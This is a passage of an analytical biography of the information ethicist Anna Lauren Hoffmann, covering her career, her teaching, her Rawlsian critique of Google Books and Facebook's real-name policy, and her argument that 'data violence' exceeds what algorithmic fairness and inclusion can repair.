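# Anna Lauren Hoffmann: career and work in information ethics

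## Training, posts, teaching and research group

Anna Lauren Hoffmann is a scholar of information and data ethics at the University of Washington Information School in Seattle. Her best-known idea is "data violence", a term for the harm that data technologies and their suppliers do to people. She also criticizes fairness and inclusion, which engineers and companies often propose as remedies when a system turns out to treat some people worse than others. She argues that a repaired system may still do harm and that talk of repair can make the harm harder to see, whereas much of the research on biased technology is about how to repair it.

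Information ethics is the study of the moral questions that arise when people collect, organise, share and use information, including questions about privacy, access to books and the use of data to make decisions about people. Discourse means the shared ways of talking about a subject that shape what seems normal, possible or right. Calling data "the new oil", for instance, makes it easier to think of personal information as a natural resource, free for anyone to extract. Distributive justice is the fair sharing of goods such as rights, opportunities and wealth. Hoffmann began her career working within this idea of justice and has spent much of it arguing that people are owed other things besides a fair share of such goods.

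### Degrees and posts

According to her UW iSchool faculty profile, Hoffmann earned a bachelor's degree in English from the University of Minnesota (2005), then a master's in library and information science (2009) and a doctorate (2014), both from the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Her master's thesis was a critical discourse analysis of "oversharing", the complaint that people tell too much about themselves. She still examines the vocabulary of moral arguments, and the profile lists discourse analysis among her specialisms.

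Michael Zimmer and Johannes Britz, both scholars of information ethics, advised Hoffmann's doctorate. She wrote a 2012 chapter with Zimmer on privacy and reputation online, and a 2013 article with Britz, Zimmer and two others that considered applying the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach to a framework of information rights. Sen judges how well people are doing by what they are actually able to do and be, rather than by what they own. In 2010 and 2011 Hoffmann gave conference talks about Facebook and the idea of personal information as property. From 2012 she named the political philosopher John Rawls in the titles of her talks, and in her dissertation she applied his theory of justice to Google Books.

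After finishing her doctorate in 2014, Hoffmann took a postdoctoral post at the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley. She probably arrived in 2014 or 2015, since she spoke at an event at the school in 2015. She was still teaching there in spring 2017, when the course page for her *INFO 88A Data and Ethics* (2017) listed a Berkeley office as her address. She must have moved to Seattle that summer, because the syllabus for *Data, Politics, and Power*, her graduate seminar at the University of Washington, lists the first class on 21 September 2017. She had already given a talk on data violence at McGill University in 2016, before the move.

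Hoffmann was an assistant professor, the entry rank on the American tenure track, when she spoke on data violence at the University of Washington on 8 January 2018, according to UW iSchool's *Research Symposiums*. She gave the same title in a report of her own in April 2021. Her present rank is unclear. The school's profile and the university news office's entry, *Anna Lauren Hoffmann*, list her as an assistant professor, but the Center for Applied Transgender Studies' *Our Fellows* lists her as an associate professor, the rank that usually comes with tenure. All three pages are undated. The school's profile has in its favour that the school employs her and that the page includes work from 2025, but the school could have updated her publications without updating her rank. She was still at the school in June 2026, when UW iSchool's *Critical Information Studies* page listed her among its researchers.

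Hoffmann is also a senior fellow of the Center for Applied Transgender Studies and an affiliate of DataLab, a data science group at the Information School.

### Courses

Data and Ethics, the Berkeley course, was a two-unit "connector", a small class that ties the university's introductory data science course to another field. Its syllabus dates from autumn 2016, and the class met for two hours a week. Hoffmann wanted students to learn basic ethical and policy frameworks and apply them to their own training. The material combined history, policy and cases, including search engines, self-driving cars and Facebook's "emotional contagion" experiment, in which the company altered users' feeds to test whether moods spread. The class followed data from collection and storage to analysis and use, and covered research ethics, privacy, discrimination and the opacity of algorithms. In their assignments,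 students examined their own social and ethical commitments as future data scientists.

The autumn 2017 seminar, Data, Politics, and Power, was much more theoretical. Hoffmann built it on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, whose *History of Sexuality* was the only required book. Foucault wrote of "biopower", power that works by managing the life, health and numbers of a population, whereas older rulers had relied on the threat of death. After an opening week on big data, the students spent two weeks on Foucault and interpreters such as Judith Butler. They then turned to history, reading about how states came to count people, how statistics helped produce the idea of a normal body, and how censuses and passports fix race and nationality on paper. Corporate data and algorithms came only in the sixth and seventh weeks, by which time students could see a Facebook ranking as a recent example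 of a long practice of counting and classifying people.

The eighth week is the closest to Hoffmann's own research. Its readings covered insurance on the lives of enslaved people, the electronic monitoring of truck drivers and the surveillance of transgender people after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also included a chapter of *Normal Life* by the legal scholar Dean Spade on "administrative violence", the harm that ordinary bureaucratic sorting does to people who do not fit its categories, which closely resembles data violence. A final paper counted for 30 per cent of the mark, and Hoffmann asked students to aim for eventual publication or presentation. Three other components counted for 20 per cent each: an abstract and annotated bibliography for the paper, attendance and participation, and a turn at opening the discussion. Short reflections written in class made up the remaining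 10 per cent.

In autumn 2020 Hoffmann taught undergraduates again, entirely online. Hoffmann's syllabus for *Data Ethics* (INFO 498A) describes the course's approach as "non-ideal theory". Rawls distinguished ideal theory, which works out the principles of a just society on the assumption that people will comply with them and that circumstances are favourable, from non-ideal theory, which deals with what to do when those assumptions fail. Later philosophers, notably Charles Mills, used the distinction to criticise ideal theory, arguing that a theory that begins by assuming away racism and conquest has little to offer people who live with the results. Defenders of ideal theory reply that without some picture of a just society nobody can tell which changes are improvements.

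Hoffmann sided with the objectors in her course, setting aside idealised values and starting from "facts of domination, oppression, and difference". Her students began with how exposure to violence already differs by race, gender, ability, class and nationality, whereas a class based on ideal theory might define fairness first and then test a lending algorithm against the definition. They then asked how far the usual remedies, such as human rights, digital access and diversity programmes, could help, and looked for alternatives in critical race theory, feminism, reproductive justice and critical trans politics. She told them at the outset that the class would not try to produce a complete set of rules for handling data.

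The reading consisted of four whole books, with two weeks for each. Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* covers automated systems that reproduce racial hierarchy while looking neutral. Michelle Murphy's *The Economization of Life* covers the history of valuing lives by their worth to an economy, and Louise Amoore's *Cloud Ethics* covers how algorithms affect ideas of responsibility. The last book was Spade's *Normal Life*, this time assigned in full.

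For each book, student groups named after comic-book heroines took turns as "firestarters", recording a conversation of 17 to 20 minutes about it. Another group recorded individual reactions of about five minutes, and then the whole class joined in. Each student negotiated a way to show what they had learned, in place of a common exam or essay. Students also chose a grade in advance and received it if they kept to the contract: an A required engaging with all four books, a B three, and a C two. The arrangement rewarded steady reading over brilliance, and it suited a pandemic term in which, as Hoffmann wrote, everyone needed some flexibility.

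The Berkeley course covered discrimination as one topic alongside privacy and research ethics. The course four years later was organised entirely around oppression and also examined the standard tools of ethics themselves. Both courses were for undergraduates, so a change of audience does not explain the difference.

### A history of teaching data ethics

Universities were adding ethics to their data science degrees in these years without agreeing on what to teach. In *Teaching Data Ethics* (2021), Hoffmann and Katherine Cross, then a doctoral student at the Information School, looked for guidance in the older literature on teaching ethics to engineers and computer scientists. The review came out of a project that the US National Science Foundation supported at several universities. Hoffmann led the project with Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley and Karen Levy and Solon Barocas of Cornell. The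 team had planned interviews and a computational analysis of documents from universities and industry, but the pandemic disrupted the schedule, and the review was an early product of the work that was still possible.

Cross did most of the searching over the summers of 2019 and 2020, and Hoffmann reviewed and synthesised the summaries. They collected about 300 works, the oldest from the 1920s. Concern about the differing ideals of engineers with different schooling already appears in a 1922 article. Some early writing tied engineering to an openly racist idea of progress. In 1940, for example, Dugald Jackson of MIT suggested that poor engineering competence might explain the struggles of Central American and African peoples, without mentioning colonialism or the slave trade. From the 1970s the literature grew and turned towards social responsibility, under the influence of Watergate and the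 protest movements of the 1960s. Teachers also began to use engineering disasters as case studies. By the 1980s, people were debating who should teach ethics and what they should teach. Hoffmann and Cross conclude that data science has in some sense "merely reinvented the ethical wheel".

Teachers have long disagreed about where ethics belongs in a degree. Some want a separate course with room for sustained argument, while others want ethics taught inside the technical courses because they think students will otherwise take it for public relations. Harvard's programme put ethics modules into fourteen computing classes and had graduate students, often philosophers, teach them. Hoffmann tends to teach ethics as a separate course, though the Berkeley connector, a distinct class attached to a technical programme, fell between the two approaches.

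The review also found that feminist ethics and questions of race entered this literature late, mostly after 1990. Hoffmann and Cross suggest that either the field was slow to catch up or white supremacy and patriarchy were good at resisting change, but their method cannot show which. They searched English-language work on higher education for the word "ethics". As they acknowledge, engineers and professional bodies were working against exclusion before 1990 under other names, and a keyword search would miss much of that. The finding is therefore stronger evidence of what people called ethics than of what engineers cared about.

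Hoffmann later presented the review in the University of Virginia webinar *Ethical (Dis)Continuities*, where she argued that data ethics teaching should learn from its precursors but also depart from them at certain points. In 2022 the University of Washington gave her a Teaching and Course Development Award.

### AfterLab

The pandemic was also the first subject of AfterLab, a research group that Hoffmann started at the Information School with two colleagues, Marika Cifor and Megan Finn. Tonia Sutherland, then at the University of Hawaiʻi, joined them. The group studies what happens after a disaster, after a person's data has passed to others, after careful attempts to govern a technology ethically have failed, and after the owner of a digital archive has died. When the school's magazine, iNews (2021), reported the launch, Hoffmann told it that the founders wanted room for "zooming out and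 asking these big, thorny questions", and Finn hoped that students would feel able to take on problems that need time.

Each founder's work covered part of the group's theme. Cifor studies archives and how power relations decide what goes into them. Finn had written a book on how information circulated after three historical earthquakes in California. Sutherland studies what happens to people's data after death, and especially what archives keep and erase of Black people's lives. According to the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Dr. Tonia Sutherland Collaborates with AfterLab, New Research Group*, she also brought an island perspective, the view that islands live with the after-effects of decisions that people on continents make. Hoffmann brought her work on the ethical debate itself and on the harms that idealised talk about data can hide.

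In the first project, the four researchers and the doctoral student Sarah Nguyễn examined how institutions use data to represent COVID-19 and its effects, particularly in relation to race and gender. Even a death count or a dashboard depends on categories that someone has chosen, and a table without a column for race cannot show that one racial group is dying faster than another. The school's Strategic Research Fund paid for the work. Meanwhile, Finn led a separate study of the labour that goes into producing COVID-19 data in the United States and India. The National Science Foundation and several private foundations funded that study.

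AfterLab still exists, at least as an affiliation. Hoffmann's profile lists her as co-director, and Cifor, now an associate professor, lists herself as a co-founder, but neither page names a current project of the group. None of the eight grants on the school's page for critical information studies belongs to AfterLab by name, and Hoffmann leads none of them. Sutherland has moved to the University of California, Los Angeles, where the Simpson Center's *Black Digital Studies* lists her in 2026. Hoffmann and Cifor have nevertheless continued to collaborate. Both signed the Feminist Data Manifest-No, a 2019 declaration of refusals and commitments about data, and in 2025 they published "What Do We Learn About AI If We Ask a Lesbian Feminist?" together in the feminist journal *Signs*.

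## Justice and self-respect in Google Books and Facebook

In her dissertation, *Google Books as Infrastructure of In/justice* (2014), Hoffmann argued that information scholars had drawn on Rawls's writing about distribution but neglected other parts of his theory that were more relevant to technology. This led her to ask how a technical system affects people's sense of their own worth. She then asked the same question about libraries and Facebook.

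### What Rawls supplies

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He argues that they would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone. They would then accept inequalities of wealth and position only if everyone had a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities worked to the greatest benefit of the worst off.

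Rawls compares people's shares by measuring "primary goods", things that people have reason to want whatever else they want from life. He doesn't use happiness as the measure because people's aims differ too much. His list of primary goods includes rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect.

Self-respect, for Rawls, combines a person's conviction that their plans are worth carrying out with confidence in their ability to do so. Someone who lacks it may have rights and money but see no point in using them, which is why Rawls calls it "perhaps the most important primary good". *Social bases of self-esteem*, an article on Rawls and the philosopher Axel Honneth, points out that a just state can supply only the social conditions in which people form a sense of their worth, not self-respect itself. For Rawls, the main condition is equal citizenship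 under laws and institutions that openly treat people as equals.

Hoffmann also relies on Rawls's idea of the "basic structure" of society, which is the major institutions, such as the constitution, the system of property, markets and the family, working together as one system. Rawls makes the basic structure the subject of justice because, from birth, it shapes what people can expect from life and even what it occurs to them to want. His principles do not directly govern the internal affairs of a church, a university or a firm.

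### The argument of the dissertation

Hoffmann begins by claiming that earlier writers who applied Rawls to information looked almost exclusively at rights of access and at information as a primary good, an approach she calls the standard account. One of her examples, *Distributive Justice and the Value of Information* (van den Hoven and Rooksby, 2008), addresses the concern that the new wealth of information is spreading unevenly, both within and between countries. Another version treats certain kinds of information, such as news, science and electoral data, as primary goods, so that Rawls's principles determine how a society should share them. Both versions focus on the digital divide and hold that policy should get more information to people who have much less of it than others.

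Her next premise is that information technologies belong to the basic structure. A catalogue or a search engine arranges relations between readers, libraries, publishers and authors, and so influences what people can find out and do. Van den Hoven and Rooksby discuss infrastructure, but as another thing that a society may distribute well or badly. On Hoffmann's view, two people with identical access to a system can still have unequal standing within it, as when two citizens have the same right to enter a courtroom but the judge takes only one of them seriously.

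The last premise comes from Rawls. He holds that the basic structure of society affects people's self-respect as well as their material shares, and he counts the social bases of self-respect among the goods of justice. Judging whether a technology is just therefore requires asking how it affects those bases. Hoffmann calls this the sociotechnical account.

The premise about the basic structure is the most open to doubt. Google Books belongs to a private company and nobody has to use it, so a strict reader of Rawls could exclude it from the basic structure, as they would churches and firms. Hoffmann's answer seems to rest on the word "infrastructure" in her title. If libraries hand over their collections for scanning, and students and scholars then search them through one company's system, the company's choices are no longer an internal matter. In a 2013 conference paper on the same subject,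 she used a "practice-dependent" reading of Rawls, in which the right principles for an institution depend partly on what it does and what relations it sets up between people. That reading allows a company's product to be included, but it still has to be settled how much people must depend on a service before it counts.

The political philosopher Iason Gabriel has since adopted a similar premise. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that the basic structure of society is a composite of sociotechnical systems, which AI increasingly shapes. He concludes that AI systems operating within this structure must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes.

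### Three neglected features

Google began scanning library books in 2004, and by 2019 it had more than 40 million books in over 400 languages. The ethical debate mostly concerned the competing interests of Google, libraries, publishers and authors, who spent years in court over copyright. Hoffmann looked for problems these parties were not disputing, using "disclosive ethics", the philosopher Philip Brey's method for finding morally important features of a technology that people do not recognise as moral choices. She reworked the Rawlsian theory, used it to pick out three features of Google Books, and then examined each under both accounts.

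One issue is the quality of the scans and of the metadata, the catalogue information such as author, date and subject. On the standard account, a blurred page provides slightly less information, but every user gets the same page, so nobody has an unfair share. On the sociotechnical account, it matters which books are badly scanned or catalogued. Suppose that the software reads modern English print well and a minority language's script poorly, or that the catalogue files a people's history under folklore. A reader from that group has the same access as everyone else, but finds that their own literature is the part of the collection that was handled without care.

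Hoffmann also examines whether readers can see a book's index in Preview mode, in which Google shows a limited selection of pages. An index is only a few pages out of several hundred, but it lays out the names and topics in a book and points from one to another, whereas a search box requires readers to know which word to type. Newcomers to a subject, with no teacher or librarian to ask, need the index most. This presumably bears on self-respect through the second half of Rawls's definition, people's confidence that they can do what they have set out to do.

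The standard account is least helpful on the remaining feature, Google's conception of the value of information, because it largely shares that conception. Google's stated mission is to organise the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful. Theorists of the digital divide also assume that information is good to have and that more people should have more of it. Neither has much reason to ask whether books might be valuable in other ways, such as long arguments to follow from beginning to end or records that a community wants to control for itself. A system built around one idea of what books are for gives less support to people whose plans don't fit that idea.

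### From a bad scan to injured self-respect

Most people who find a blurred page are annoyed and look for another copy. Annoyance is much milder than doubting that one's plans are worth pursuing, and an analysis of the system cannot show how many readers, if any, feel such doubt. Hoffmann's argument does not strictly depend on such readers, because Rawls is concerned with the social bases of self-respect, and a condition can be unjust even when a particular person keeps their confidence. But she then needs another way to tell which conditions are bad enough to count, since almost any clumsy software makes somebody feel incompetent.

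Disputes over Rawls's own use of the idea make this harder. According to Stark's *Rawlsian Self-Respect*, most commentators think his argument shifts between two different ideals. Philosophers commonly distinguish a person's sense of being anyone's equal from their confidence in their own abilities and projects, which many call self-esteem. A missing index may lower a student's confidence, but it hardly amounts to a denial of the student's equal standing, which would be a much more serious complaint.

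Eyal (2005), in *'Perhaps the most important primary good'*, argues that once a confusion in Rawls's treatment of self-respect is corrected, a consistent Rawls has to endorse absolute economic equality, give up the priority of liberty or accept other illiberal conclusions. If self-respect has such far-reaching consequences in a theory of the whole economy, anyone who applies it to the design of a book search also needs to say how much it counts against other goods.

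A defender of the standard account can reply that access matters more. Google gives a student who lives far from any research library millions of books, even if some are badly scanned, and Rawls favours the arrangement that does most for those who have least. Being able to read the books is presumably good for self-respect too. I think this reply would usually succeed if Google had to choose between rescanning a million poor copies and scanning a million new books. It is much weaker when Google can fix an error, such as a wrong date, without reducing anyone's access to books.

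Hoffmann's case is stronger for errors that visibly fall on a particular group than for a smudged page, because they bear more directly on a person's standing. *Privacy, Intellectual Freedom, and Self-Respect* (2016), a chapter for librarians, discusses one such case, known as #AmazonFAIL. In April 2009 thousands of books, many of them on gay and lesbian themes, lost their sales rankings on Amazon and dropped out of some searches and bestseller lists. Amazon blamed a cataloguing error that had marked them as "adult". The books were still on sale, so a count of available titles would have shown no change. But a gay teenager looking for a novel could learn from the episode that Amazon's system classed stories about people like them with pornography.

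### Libraries, librarians and the wider literature

In the same chapter, Hoffmann criticises "Library 2.0", a mid-2000s movement to bring the interactive features of newer websites into library services. She argues that libraries that adopt it uncritically risk pushing aside users who cannot navigate complex and opaque systems of data collection. Also in 2016, she presented the argument about Google Books in a *Library Quarterly* article subtitled "Information Justice beyond Distributions". Librarians are a sensible audience for it because, unlike individual readers, they choose catalogues, negotiate with vendors and decide which collections to hand over for scanning.

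Her claim about earlier research needed more support than a few examples. If other scholars had already written about self-respect or the basic structure, the gap she had found would be smaller than she said. In *Beyond distributions and primary goods*, Hoffmann (2017) therefore reviewed uses of Rawls in information science and technology literature since 1990. The title describes where she wanted the field to go, but it is slightly misleading, because the social bases of self-respect are on Rawls's own list of primary goods. Her objection is to treating every good as something an institution can count and hand out. In later work she directed this objection at the focus on distribution itself.

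Hoffmann had meanwhile considered Google Books from the perspective of librarians. In *Digitizing Books, Obscuring Women's Work* (2016), she and Raina Bloom, then at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argue that the project imposes a search engine's ideals of rationality and efficiency on entire collections of recorded knowledge. They examine the project through what dh+lib's *RESOURCE* notice calls "the gendered history of librarianship". Women have long done most of the work of cataloguing, preserving and lending books in American libraries. When a company presents access to those books as a feat of engineering, people can easily forget that someone had to select and care for them first. Rawls thought that people's sense of worth depends partly on whether others appreciate what they do, so the dissertation's question applies to librarians as well as to readers.

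### Facebook's language and its real-name rule

The research on Facebook began over drinks at a conference, where Hoffmann and her colleagues complained that Facebook could see so much of its users while they had no comparable view of the company. According to Carson in *The Privacy Advisor Podcast*, they enlisted research assistants and collected everything that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had ever said in public, including interviews, videos and posts on his own page. They called the archive the Zuckerberg Files. In 2014 Hoffmann gave a conference talk on how Zuckerberg spoke about privacy and control.

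With Nicholas Proferes and Michael Zimmer, she then used the archive for a 2018 article in *New Media & Society* on how Zuckerberg's language constructs both Facebook and its users. To "construct" something here means to describe it so often, and from a position of such influence, that the description helps settle what people take it to be. Facebook introduced itself in 2004 as an online directory for colleges. It later called itself a "social utility", and for years its stated mission was to make the world "more open and connected", a phrase the article uses in its title. These descriptions lead people to judge the company differently. People expect a directory to be accurate and may want the government to regulate a utility. If the company's purpose is to open and connect the world, a user who keeps things private starts to seem like an obstacle to progress.

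The archive is good evidence of how Zuckerberg wanted people to see the company, but weaker evidence of what he believed, because executives prepare much of what they say in public. It also cannot show whether users came to think in his terms. Carson rightly writes only that the repeated story "may" affect public consciousness.

Zuckerberg told the journalist David Kirkpatrick that having two identities showed a lack of integrity. Facebook required people to use their real names and could close the accounts of those who didn't. Oliver Haimson and Hoffmann examined this rule in a 2016 article in *First Monday*, "Constructing and Enforcing 'Authentic' Identity Online", with particular attention to people whose identities do not fit the usual expectations. Enforcement depended heavily on users reporting other users' names as false. Facebook could then lock a reported account until its owner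 produced identification.

In September 2014 Facebook's real-name rule locked out drag performers in San Francisco whom almost everyone knew by their stage names. Native American users lost accounts because their surnames looked invented. Transgender people whose documents carried a former name and people hiding from an abusive partner were also at risk. Facebook apologised to the performers that October, and in December 2015 it began letting people explain special circumstances, but it kept the rule. The company argued that people behave better under their own names, which may often be true, but the reporting tool also gave harassers an easy way to get someone they disliked thrown off the site.

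Hoffmann's UW iSchool profile lists a 2016 talk called "Non-Normative Identities and the Sociotechnical Bases of Self-Respect", which adapts Rawls's phrase to cases of this kind. These cases suit her argument much better than Google Books does. Someone who holds the standard view would certainly notice a locked Facebook account, because its owner has lost access to something valuable. But they would have to regard the problem as solved once Facebook reopened the account under the name on the owner's identity card. For a transgender woman whose card still carries her former name, that remedy would show that name to everyone she knows.

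## Data violence and the limits of fairness and inclusion

Hoffmann calls harms of this kind data violence. She used the term in the title of a 2018 Medium essay, "Data Violence and How Bad Engineering Choices Can Damage Society". *Terms of inclusion* (2020) defines it as violence of any kind, including material and symbolic violence, "inflicted by and through data technologies and their purveyors", the companies and agencies that supply the technology. Symbolic violence includes labels and stereotypes that present some people as inferior.

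The idea extends Dean Spade's "administrative violence", which Hoffmann's students had encountered in his book *Normal Life*. Spade argues that when a state sorts people by race, gender or national origin, it helps create the categories it claims only to record. He writes mainly about governments, but Hoffmann includes private companies because the two are hard to separate. States consult data held by internet companies, and those companies appeal to public ideals such as freedom of speech, partly to avoid regulation.

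Data violence is broader than algorithmic bias, which usually means a correctable fault that skews a system's results against some group. Hoffmann's term also covers systems that work exactly as intended. It is also broader than "algorithmic violence", which the artist and researcher Mimi Onuoha uses in *On Algorithmic Violence* (2017) for what an automated system does when it prevents people from meeting their basic needs. Both terms would cover a program that wrongly cuts off someone's food benefits, but only Hoffmann's covers a paper register that helps soldiers find people, or a degrading search result that does not keep anyone from meeting basic needs.

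Her historical examples show why the difference between data violence and bias matters. In the nineteenth century, special censuses of the Choctaw, Creek and Eastern Cherokee peoples laid the groundwork for the US government to force them from their lands to territory west of the Mississippi. Census data later helped officials intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Better data would not have made either operation just, and a census that missed fewer Cherokee households would have made the removal more thorough. Hoffmann's definition covers harm "through" data as well as "by" it, so it applies even if the policy was the violence and the census was a tool.

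Airport body scanners are a less clear-cut case. The software compares a traveller's body with what it treats as normal for a man or a woman, so it can flag a transgender traveller's body as an anomaly, and an officer then has to search them. The ordinary idea of bias explains much of this. The false alarms mostly affect one group, and an auditor could count them if they knew which travellers were transgender. Hoffmann's term "data violence" also covers the injury of having one's body marked as suspicious, and it raises the question of why a checkpoint needs to sort people by sex at all.

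Some engineers think such complaints are overblown. *Data Violence*, a discussion case for the US National High School Ethics Bowl (NHSEB), describes their view that these are unfortunate side effects of software that mostly works very well, and that developers did not cause the wider injustices some systems reflect. The case also includes the reply that engineers choose what to treat as normal and which unusual users to test for. This reply works well for the scanner, because a designer picked the template, but less well for a programmer who maintains one component of a large system. Hoffmann's definition does not cover how to divide the blame among purveyors.

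### Looking for someone to blame

Computer scientists have mostly responded to biased systems by defining fairness mathematically and building systems that meet the definition. Hoffmann (2019) argues in *Where fairness fails* that this work repeats mistakes critics had already found in American antidiscrimination discourse, the legal and political language of rights, due process and equal treatment.

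The legal scholar Alan Freeman, one of these critics, argued in 1978 that the US Supreme Court had narrowed antidiscrimination law through its ideas of fault and causation. Victims had to find a blameworthy person who had broken a norm that everyone else supposedly shared, and then link that person's conduct to a specific injury. Suppose a Black applicant fails a hiring test after years in a badly funded school in a segregated district. The employer who set the test did not segregate the district, so under this approach the case leaves out much of what went wrong.

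Hoffmann finds the same habit in work on algorithms, where researchers look for a prejudiced designer, an unrepresentative dataset or a faulty model. Many accept that discrimination can be unintentional, but she thinks this merely replaces "bad actors" with "bad data" or "bad algorithms". She notes how often people write that biases "sneak in" to a system, as if they came from nowhere. She criticizes unconscious bias training in similar terms, writing that after a few all-day seminars we "count our demons exorcized".

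Yet people often get a problem fixed by finding its specific cause. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) lists some successes. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased by gender, and British police changed a risk tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for such changes. But he agrees with much of Hoffmann's diagnosis and thinks only a few cases fit this pattern. In hiring, for example, vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but no independent party has checked whether the products can predict who will do a job well.

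### One category at a time

Hoffmann next draws on Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who introduced the idea of intersectionality. Crenshaw studied employment cases that Black women had lost. Courts judged their race discrimination claims by how Black men were treated, and their sex discrimination claims by how white women were treated. An employer who treated both groups tolerably could therefore mistreat Black women without appearing to discriminate by race or sex.

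The same thing can happen in machine learning. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. With 100 people in each of the four groups, it accepts half of the men, women, Black applicants and white applicants. It looks perfectly fair by race alone and by sex alone, but it rejects all 100 Black women.

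Kearns and his co-authors propose to test fairness across a very large number of subgroups. They prove that this is computationally hard in the worst case, but show that standard learning methods can do it in practice. Their procedure is a game in which a "Learner" proposes classifiers and an "Auditor" searches for the subgroup that each one treats worst. On a real dataset about communities and crime, they roughly equalised false positive rates across groups defined by 18 protected attributes. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments by the same team in which common fairness methods often passed the test for each group separately but failed badly for combinations of groups.

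Hoffmann calls the subgroup method an improvement but denies that it is intersectional. Intersectional analysis, she writes, means examining how institutions produce and rank categories, not "randomly combining infinite variables" to see which disadvantages appear. Her description is a little unfair to Kearns and colleagues, who restrict themselves to structured subgroups because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Their audit also makes exactly the comparison that the courts refused to make for Black women. But it takes the categories "Black" and "woman" as given and cannot explain how they came to matter so much in hiring.

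Hoffmann also criticises both the law and computer science for paying attention only to disadvantage. Courts, for example, ask whether race hurt a Black applicant but seldom ask how it helped a white one. *The unremarked optimum* (Stevens, Hoffmann and Florini, 2021) applies this criticism to the history of databases. In the 1970s, engineers developed new ways to structure digital records and optimise them for convenience. The article argues that the key texts of this "database revolution" treated whiteness, meaning norms that help to preserve white dominance, as the best case without mentioning it. It finds similar assumptions about sex. One influential text on data modelling, by Jean-Raymond Abrial, shows how to record a person's sex with the value "masculine" and never uses the word "feminine". Such examples are good evidence of what engineers took for granted, but much weaker evidence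 of how later databases affected people.

The law article *Race-Aware Algorithms* is more hopeful about American discrimination law than Hoffmann is. It argues that correcting a starting point that already favours some people need not favour anyone else. Designers generally have to take race into account to find and remove racial bias, and some scholars assume that this itself discriminates against white people and needs special justification. The article replies that there is no single correct model from which a fairer one departs, because designers make many choices and several models may predict equally well while giving different answers about individuals. Collecting better data or redefining the problem therefore need not count as discrimination at all. This argument counters a reading of Hoffmann in which the law leaves designers no room, but it does not address her complaint about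 structure, since everything the article defends is still a change to a model.

### Equal errors, unequal harm

Hoffmann also criticises measures that compare error rates across groups, and here she gets a definition slightly wrong. She says that the "equal opportunity" constraint seeks parity in both false positives and false negatives. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, who proposed the measure, call that stricter condition "equalized odds". Their equal opportunity applies only to people with the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. If $A$ is the group, $Y=1$ means that a person would repay and $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the lender approves the loan, it requires

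$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1).$$

Equal opportunity places no condition on people who would default. Using about 300,000 American credit scores, Hardt and his co-authors estimated that a lender could keep 92.8 per cent of its maximum profit under equal opportunity but only 80.2 per cent under equalized odds. The slip is common, and Kearns and his co-authors also use the name loosely. It hardly weakens Hoffmann's argument, which is about what happens after the system has made its errors.

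Hoffmann points out that better-off people have more time and money to contest a wrong decision. In an invented example, a fraud detector wrongly flags 10 per cent of the people in each of two groups of 1,000 innocent people, so 100 people in each group face a false accusation. In the better-off group, 80 of them get the decision overturned, compared with 20 in the other group. That leaves 20 people harmed in the better-off group and 80 in the other, although the error rates were identical.

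A defender of fairness measures could reply that the auditor should have compared the groups after the appeals. That would catch the problem in this example, but it requires following people through an institution, which is much more work than testing a model. Hardt and colleagues warn that satisfying their measure does not prove that a system is fair. Narayanan adds that campaigners have found it harder to win proper appeals than to get statistical disparities fixed, partly because appeals need paid staff and automation was meant to save that money. In the Netherlands, a system that accused people of welfare fraud without giving them a proper chance to appeal led to a scandal that brought down the government.

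### Harms that redistribution cannot repair

Hoffmann's last argument in *Where fairness fails* is that antidiscrimination discourse concentrates on rights, opportunities and resources. She had already urged Rawls's readers to look beyond these goods to self-respect. Here she draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young and other critics of distributive justice, who hold that justice also depends on who makes decisions and whose body or behaviour counts as normal. For example, a wheelchair user may have the same legal right as everyone else to enter a building, but cannot use that right if the architect left out a ramp.

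Hoffmann surveyed research on data and discrimination and found that it mostly covers policing, jobs, credit, education and consumer protection. She thinks this leaves out harms to dignity, such as the degrading results that Safiya Noble found when she searched Google for "black girls". A company can repay lost money, but an apology or a tweak to the ranking does much less for someone insulted by the results. Narayanan gives a similar example from hiring, where some employers make applicants for low-paid jobs play computer games or talk to a camera while software scores them. He thinks this demeans the applicants even if the software treats every race and gender alike.

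Hoffmann goes further and says that for people at the bottom of the social hierarchy, a focus on rights and resources "has not worked". She cites mass incarceration and the growing racial wealth gap in the United States. These facts show that the problem persists, but to show that the approach failed, she would also need some idea of how things would have gone without it. She concedes that rights and resources can help oppressed people and may belong in future solutions.

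Hoffmann's overall verdict is similarly uncertain. Early in the paper she writes of "(perhaps fatal) limits" of antidiscrimination discourse, but at the end she says she is not offering "some fatal diagnosis". The two statements are consistent if the limits are fatal only to the hope that antidiscrimination could bring about social justice by itself. She also restricts her discussion to the United States, so showing that her criticisms apply where courts do not share the American focus on fault would take separate work.

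### Inclusion as discursive violence

Companies accused of bias often promise to be more inclusive. In *Terms of inclusion*, Hoffmann argues that this promise can itself be a form of discursive violence, a way of talking that makes oppressive conditions seem normal and so weakens resistance to them. She models her argument on Cynthia Enloe's account of militarisation, in which a society comes to depend on military values and to see them as both useful and ordinary.

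The argument begins when a company admits that its product has harmed people and explains that it had left them out. The proposed remedy is to include them by collecting more data and improving the product, which the company's own engineers are then best placed to do. Critics who wanted the company not to collect the data or build the system now seem to oppose progress. Hoffmann notes that the word "no" is nearly absent from discussions of data ethics. Meanwhile, the company gains praise, more detailed information about its users and some protection from regulators.

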